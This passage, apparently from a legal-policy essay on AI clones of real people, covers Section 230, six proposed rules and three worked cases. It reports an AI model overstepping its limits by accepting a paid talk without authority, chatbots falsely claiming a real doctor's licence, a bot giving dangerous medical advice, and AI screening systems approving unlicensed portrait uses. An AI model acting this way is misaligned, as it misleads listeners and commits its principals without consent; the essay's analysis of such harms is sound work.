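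A disclaimer telling users to treat the conversation as fiction would contradict the sales pitch for an authorised clone, since people pay for the dermatologist's clone because she is a real expert. The app could more credibly say that the clone gives general information and that she has not reviewed the conversation. Even then, "I am licensed in Pennsylvania" would be false when the software says it in her voice, and a medical board might reasonably object that it licensed only her. She could also get into trouble with the board herself, since the state's AI task force is examining whether licensed professionals are using companion bots inappropriately.

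### Section 230 and characters that users build

If a user created the character, the platform may also rely on Section 230, which gives websites immunity for what their users post. The immunity covers only information that comes from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. Two parties can therefore be responsible for the same words, and a platform that helped create them loses its immunity. Newsday reported that the Pennsylvania suit could prompt court decisions on whether Section 230 protects AI chatbots.

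The flat-sharing site Roommates.com made its users answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, then used the answers to match them. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit denied it immunity for that part of the service because the site had materially contributed to the alleged housing discrimination. But the court allowed immunity for an open comment box in which users wrote whatever they liked.

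A character page is much like the comment box. The user wrote Emilie's name and the line about being her patient, so Section 230 would probably protect Character.AI if someone sued over those words alone. The replies are different because they mention Imperial College, seven years of practice and a Pennsylvania licence, none of which appear in that one-line description. Unless the creator supplied these details in instructions that visitors couldn't see, Character.AI's model made them up, and the state objects to them most.

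The company could argue that its model is a neutral tool that only develops what users ask for. Courts have protected search engines that display automated extracts from other people's pages. The comparison would be fair if the user had written a false licence number into Emilie's instructions and the bot had repeated it, but it is unconvincing when the model invents the number, because nobody else provided it. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside Section 230's immunity, but the Court decided the case without ruling on that law. In 2024 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression and so not immune. If choosing which video to show counts as a platform's own speech, writing a reply should count more clearly, although a Pennsylvania state court doesn't have to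 follow that decision.

Garcia's case might have clarified some of this. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reports that Character.AI's main defences were free speech and the argument that its app was not a product. In May 2025 the judge allowed product claims over defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age checks, rather than over the ideas its characters expressed. Section 230 is a weaker defence against such claims because they concern how the company designed its service. But the parties settled, and Garcia dismissed the case in October 2026 before any court had decided whether the chatbot's output was speech.

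Section 230 could protect the platform from some defamation claims by the real psychiatrist in Philadelphia but not others. If she sued over a false statement that a user had written on the character page, the platform would probably be immune, even if it had ignored her complaint. It probably would not be immune if she sued over false statements that the model made in her name. The immunity is unlikely to help at all when a deployer builds the imitation itself, as Grammarly did with Expert Review, because there is no character page written by a user.

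## A set of rules, tested on three cases

A clone can comply with the laws on AI notices, endorsements and publicity and still mislead listeners about whose advice they are getting. Danaher and Nyholm's conditions for using a digital duplicate would help, but they are ethical advice that nobody has to follow. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* proposes backing them with enforceable legal rights. Danaher doubts that safeguards will be enough, and wrote in Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024) that the risks are significant and hard to mitigate.

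The following six rules are one proposal for closing the gaps.

| Rule | Based on | Does present law require it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody presents an AI to others as a real person without that person's consent, which specifies the uses and which the person can withdraw | Right of publicity | Partly. US law mostly covers commercial use, and contracts usually decide how consent ends | Checking permission for each use, and sometimes shutting down a clone that customers like |
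| 2. Listeners learn that an AI is speaking, whether the named person agreed, and whether that person approved the words. They learn it again when they sincerely ask or are about to rely on an answer | Ghostwriting norms and AI disclosure laws | The AI part, in the EU and some US states | Lower trust and more notices |
| 3. The AI recommends no product in the person's name unless the person holds that view | Endorsement rules | Mostly, in US advertising | Fewer recommendations |
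| 4. Listeners can see what the AI may agree to | Agency law | No, but a hidden limit may not protect whoever set it | Delay, and less privacy in negotiations |
| 5. The deployer compensates the listener first, then recovers the money from whoever was at fault | Agency law and negligent misrepresentation | Partly. Some companies have had to answer for their own chatbots | Insurance and higher prices |
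| 6. The deployer keeps records that the named person can inspect and correct | Data protection and licensing contracts | Partly in the EU, elsewhere mostly by contract | Storage, and a risk to listeners' privacy |

### Consent to uses, not sentences

The consent rule applies only to imitations that other people see. Bukingolts distinguishes these from imitations people make purely for themselves, which nobody could police without searching private computers. The rule therefore fails to protect someone whose ex-partner has built a private chatbot of them. Parody and obvious fiction would also stay legal.

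Bonagiri and colleagues propose separate permissions for collecting someone's data, modelling how they think, acting for them and sharing the model with others. Their fictional designer, Maya, could let her twin draft messages but not send them, and attend meetings but not commit to deadlines. In *Clones in the Machine*, Brooke (2025) proposes "dynamic" consent, which people can adjust over time, for clones used in academic research.

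Using a chatbot shouldn't count as permission to build a clone of the user. *AI YOU Town* recommends explicit consent before any real use, but its design lets the system create a clone from a user's conversations without the user setting one up.

A serious objection is that nobody can consent to words that don't exist yet. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* that people can agree to the first use of their data but can't meaningfully agree to everything a model may later produce from it, a problem they call the "consent gap". Binker Cosen (2026) adds in *Illusions of Control* that control of a replica gradually passes from the person to the platform that hosts it. She isn't hostile to the technology, and arranged for her own replica to take over when her phone rang during a talk.

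People often agree to things they can't fully foresee. An employer doesn't know everything a new receptionist will say, but can define the job and end it. Consent to a clone can work similarly if it covers a list of uses and the person can stop the clone when it goes wrong. Consent must also be freely given, which is doubtful when an employer asks to copy its staff. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that people should be able to refuse a twin without losing access to work, education or care.

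Withdrawal seems technically feasible, at least in simple cases. Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, tested whether five AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, would respect a licence to use Ren's portrait. Some licence records permitted the requested use, while others recorded a refusal, a withdrawal or permission for a different purpose. When the prompt stated that the use required valid permission, the systems approved none of the 540 requests that lacked it in this part of the study. When the prompt omitted this rule and asked for an advertising brief, the systems wrote the brief in 12 of 75 cases without valid permission, though none of the 12 involved a refusal or a withdrawal.

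The study used one person's portrait and tidy records, and it did not test whether a conversational clone keeps to its permitted topics. Ren is also involved in a commercial project on licensed likenesses. Still, the study suggests that models can follow a withdrawal if the deployer records it and tells them to check.

### Telling listeners who approved the words

A clone of a professor could open with "I'm an AI version of Professor Reed. She agreed to this, but she hasn't seen my answers." A practical message that the named person has read and approved would need no notice, since that person already answers for it. Bonagiri and colleagues would also label messages that a person wrote with a twin's help. That label could lower trust in the sender while giving the recipient of a dinner invitation little useful information.

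The clone would have to repeat the notice when a listener sincerely asks who is speaking. Someone who asks a novelist's bot whether it's human during a pirate story may just want it to stay in character, but someone who asks after describing chest pain is asking sincerely. If the software can't tell whether the question is sincere, it should give the true answer, because one line out of character does little damage to a story. It should also repeat the notice when a listener mentions a decision about health, money, the law or a deadline.

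Requiring disclosure would stop some uses from working. In the interviews by Liu and colleagues, one imagined clone turned down invitations for its owner, which was useful only if friends didn't know it was a clone. People imagining themselves as the friend almost always wanted to know, while owners were sometimes less keen to tell them. Most participants thought disclosure should depend on the case.

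That is a reasonable argument for exceptions, but not for letting the owner decide alone, because the owner benefits from the concealment and the friend is misled. Wellyanto and colleagues would accept undisclosed impersonation only in narrow, low-stakes situations, which might include keeping a surprise party secret but not repeatedly avoiding a friend.

### Recommendations and promises

The recommendation rule goes further than US endorsement law because it also covers unpaid recommendations. Some listeners would want the clone's best guess about what an expert would choose, and the deployer could still offer that guess under its own name: "Dr Shah hasn't evaluated this cream, but it meets the criteria in her book." Listeners would still get the information, without the false impression that she had made the judgement. The clone's answer would be poor evidence of her own judgement anyway,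 because people's answers matched their digital twins' only weakly in Peng and colleagues' experiments.

For promises, Wellyanto and colleagues suggest letting a twin act alone only on low-stakes tasks and requiring human approval for financial commitments or legally binding decisions. They also suggest a way for platforms to verify that a twin has its user's permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a stricter check, in which businesses such as banks and airlines would refuse to deal with AI agents that can't prove they are legally registered. An airline could build that check into its booking system, but someone who gets a text from a friend's account is unlikely to look it up in a register.

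Users can easily get into the habit of approving messages without reading them carefully. The best remedy is to ask for approval rarely. If an assistant sends 200 messages a week and four of them involve money or a contract, its user is more likely to read those four carefully than all 200. Asking for approval only when money or a contract is involved will miss some important messages, because an apology to an estranged brother may matter more than a $500 order.

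### Compensation and records

Under the compensation rule, a listener would have to show that they reasonably relied on the AI and that someone responsible for it had been careless or had broken one of the other rules. They wouldn't have to work out who was at fault among the deployer, the developer and the named person, who might each blame the others.

A two-person company that rents a large developer's model could fairly complain that it might have to pay for a fault it couldn't have found. But it chose the model and could have tested it and bought insurance, whereas the listener may not even know who developed it. The company's right to recover the money from the developer would be worthless if the developer's standard terms excluded it, so the law would have to stop developers from disclaiming responsibility for their own faults. Models would probably cost more as a result, and some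 small companies would stop offering clones.

Working out who was at fault requires records. Bonagiri and colleagues propose that high-risk systems log the model version, its instructions, its permissions and any human approval. They also think people should be able to challenge a twin just by objecting that it no longer represents them, without technical proof that it's wrong. *AI YOU Town* similarly recommends letting users inspect and correct the traits the system has inferred about them.

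These records could be used to spy on listeners. To reduce that risk, deployers could remove names, limit who sees the records and delete them after a fixed period, though removing names won't do much to hide people's identities in a small group where everyone knows who has been ill.

The right to correct a clone also needs a limit. Liu and colleagues found that most owners wanted their clones to show only their good side, while the people talking to the clones preferred an honest picture. Named people should therefore be able to change what the clone says in future, but not the record of what it has already said.

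### A tutoring clone gives the wrong deadline

Suppose a university runs an authorised clone of a history professor. A student asks when the essay is due, and the clone answers "Friday", which it found in last year's syllabus. This year's deadline is Tuesday. The student submits on Thursday, two days late, and loses ten marks for each day, so a 68 becomes a 48.

The university deployed the clone, so it owes the student a remedy. The best one is to treat the essay as on time and restore the 68. If the lower mark had also cost the student a $1,000 scholarship, the university should replace that money. If a software supplier had promised to delete old syllabuses and hadn't, the university could recover the $1,000 from the supplier. If the professor had moved the deadline without telling anyone, the mistake would be hers, but the university would still have to put things right with the student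 first.

The wording of the question matters. A student who asks "When is it due?" can reasonably rely on the answer. But a student who knows the deadline is Tuesday and asks "Can I hand it in on Friday?" is asking for an extension. If the page states that the clone can't grant extensions, that student should have checked with the professor, even if the clone replied "Friday is fine".

The notice about relying on answers works badly here because students rely on every answer about a deadline. They would see the notice constantly and soon stop reading it. A link to the official course page would protect them better. The recommendation rule wouldn't apply unless the clone also promoted something, such as a paid study guide.

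The conversation records would help the university find everyone else who was told "Friday". But the professor marks these students, and some of them may have told her clone that they were struggling or found her lectures dull. Her right to inspect the records conflicts with their privacy, even if their names are removed. Someone who doesn't mark the course should search the records and show her only the answers that need correcting.

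Withdrawing consent can also hurt students. If the professor leaves mid-term and withdraws permission, students lose a tutor they were counting on. The university should stop using her name and voice at once, but it could keep an unnamed tutor running on any course materials it still has the right to use.

### A novelist's bot gives medical advice

A fan builds a chatbot of a living novelist on a public platform without asking her. She once wrote a memoir about her illness. A reader asks the bot about his blood-pressure tablets, and it replies, "I threw mine away and never felt better." He stops taking his tablets and ends up in hospital.

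The novelist owes the reader nothing, because she had no part in the bot. The fan and the platform broke the consent rule. The exception for fiction might protect a bot that puts her in a comic story about pirates, but not one that answers questions about a real person's medicine as though she were advising him. If the bot had also named a herbal supplement she had never recommended, it would have broken the recommendation rule.

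Both the fan and the platform made the bot available to the reader, so both count as deployers. The platform should pay first, since it runs the service and is more likely to have the money. It could recover the money from the fan if the fan had written the advice into the bot's instructions. If the model generated the advice without such an instruction, the loss should stay with the platform or pass to the model's developer. The reader's claim would be weaker if he knew that a fan had made the bot, because a court might decide that it was unreasonable to give up his tablets on its advice.

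An honest notice would have to state that the novelist hadn't agreed to the bot or approved its answers, and that the bot had no authority to speak for her. This would make him less likely to believe the advice was hers, but she might still object to appearing in the conversation at all.

Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that people could have unauthorised clones removed by filing "identity infringement" claims, modelled on the notices that copyright owners send to websites under US law. Copyright notices can be abused, and an easily offended author might use identity claims against satire. The fan should therefore have a quick way to appeal, though the bot should stop giving medical advice in the meantime.

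The novelist needs the right to remove the clone, and the right to correct it makes little sense for her. If she edited its medical answers, she would be helping to run something she never wanted, and readers might take her edits as approval. Inspecting the records would also mean reading strangers' accounts of their health.

Removing the bot also conflicts with the reader's claim, because he needs the conversation as evidence. The platform should take the bot offline immediately but keep a sealed copy of the relevant exchanges until his claim is over.

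### An assistant accepts an invitation and a fee

An architect lets an AI assistant answer her email. A conference organiser offers her $2,000 to give a talk, and the assistant replies, "I'd be delighted." The organiser buys her a non-refundable $600 flight. A week later the architect discovers the exchange and refuses to go because a client's competitor is sponsoring the event. The organiser hires a replacement for $2,500 and buys another $600 flight.

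If a court treats the reply as the architect's acceptance, she owes the organiser $1,100, because the organiser expected to spend $2,600 and has spent $3,700. If the court compensates only for money wasted by relying on the message, she owes $600 for the first flight. If she had given the talk after all, the organiser would owe her the $2,000.

She is both the deployer and the named person, so she answers first. If she had told the assistant to accept any speaking engagement, she bears the loss. If she had told it to ask her before accepting a fee, and a software fault made it skip that step, she should be able to recover the money from the developer. It is awkward, though, for a private person to have to pay $1,100 and then pursue a large company for it. For consumer products, perhaps the developer should pay the organiser directly.

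A notice under the reply could have prevented the dispute: "An AI sent this and the architect hasn't read it. It can suggest dates but can't agree fees." An organiser who bought the flight after reading that would have little reason to complain.

Showing the limits can also weaken her bargaining position. If the line stated that the assistant may accept any fee above $1,500, organisers would have little reason to offer her $2,000. She should have to reveal which kinds of agreement need her approval, but not the amounts she would accept. The recommendation rule would apply if the organiser asked for a sentence praising the sponsor's design software and the assistant supplied one. She has given no opinion on the software, so the assistant should refuse or ask her.

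The architect can inspect the records and withdraw her consent by turning the assistant off, but the organiser, whose emails the assistant also read, can do neither. The six rules leave this gap because they require consent only from the person the AI speaks as.

Wellyanto and colleagues propose to fill this gap with controls inside messaging platforms. The platform would tell people when a correspondent connects an AI to their conversation, and let them refuse it access to that conversation or end the access later. They leave open whether access should require the other person's agreement or only allow an objection, partly because nobody can get permission from everyone in a ten-year-old archive. These controls would also fail if an assistant read a copy of the messages on the user's computer, as OpenAI's plugin does.

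### Four simpler alternatives

Legislators could choose something simpler than six rules. Bukingolts notes that the EU relies on disclosure, while Tennessee's law on voice clones relies on consent. Legislators could also leave the matter to contracts, or make deployers pay for all the harm their clones cause.

| Alternative | Professor's clone | Novelist's bot | Architect's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
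| Ban on imitation without consent | No help, because she agreed | Stops the bot if the ban covers text | No help, because she set it up |
| AI disclosure alone | The student may still believe the date | The reader may still think the novelist approved | The organiser may still think the architect approved |
| Licensing by contract | Settles who pays between university and professor, but gives the student no clear claim | No help, because there is no licence | The developer's terms don't protect the organiser |
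| Strict liability for deployers | The university pays even if nobody was careless | The reader gets paid, but the novelist may still be imitated | The architect pays even if the assistant disobeyed her |

A ban on replicas made without consent would be the first rule on its own. The idea has political momentum in US states, but its reach would depend heavily on how the law defined a replica. Binker Cosen explains that replica laws in New York, California and Illinois focus on realistic copies of a voice or likeness. A ban with a similar definition would not cover the novelist's bot if the bot only wrote text. Even a broader ban would not help people misled by an authorised clone.

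Disclosing only that AI was used requires the least work and is the easiest to check, but the disclosure can be mistaken for permission. Ren found this in AI systems that reviewed requests to use a portrait in an advertisement. With no licence record or information about the image's origin, they approved none of 29 requests. When the prompt added a record stating where the image came from, they approved 5 of 30. When that record also named the company making the request as the image's copyright owner, they approved 8 of 30.

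All 13 approvals involved an AI-generated portrait of Ren. Each time, the system's reasoning was that an AI-generated image didn't show a real person and so didn't need anyone's permission. The numbers are small, and people may not make the same mistake, but companies that use AI to screen content should state in its instructions that an AI-generated image can still show a real person.

Licensing by contract suits famous people with good lawyers. It lets a professor and a university agree on details that no law could anticipate, and they would still need a contract for those details under the six rules. But students don't negotiate the licence, and ordinary people usually have to accept a platform's standard terms.

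Strict liability would be best for an injured listener, who wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. It would also give deployers a strong reason to test their clones. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests a rule close to strict liability for some AI agents, under which the person legally responsible for an agent could be liable for anything done by an unregistered copy that the agent creates.

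The drawback of strict liability is that deployers would pay for mistakes that reasonable care couldn't have prevented. A university might respond by closing a free tutoring clone that helps thousands of students and occasionally gets a deadline wrong. Students would lose more from the closure than from the wrong deadlines, which the university can correct afterwards. Strict liability makes more sense for clones that give medical or financial advice for money, because the harm can be permanent and the deployer can include the cost of insurance in its price.
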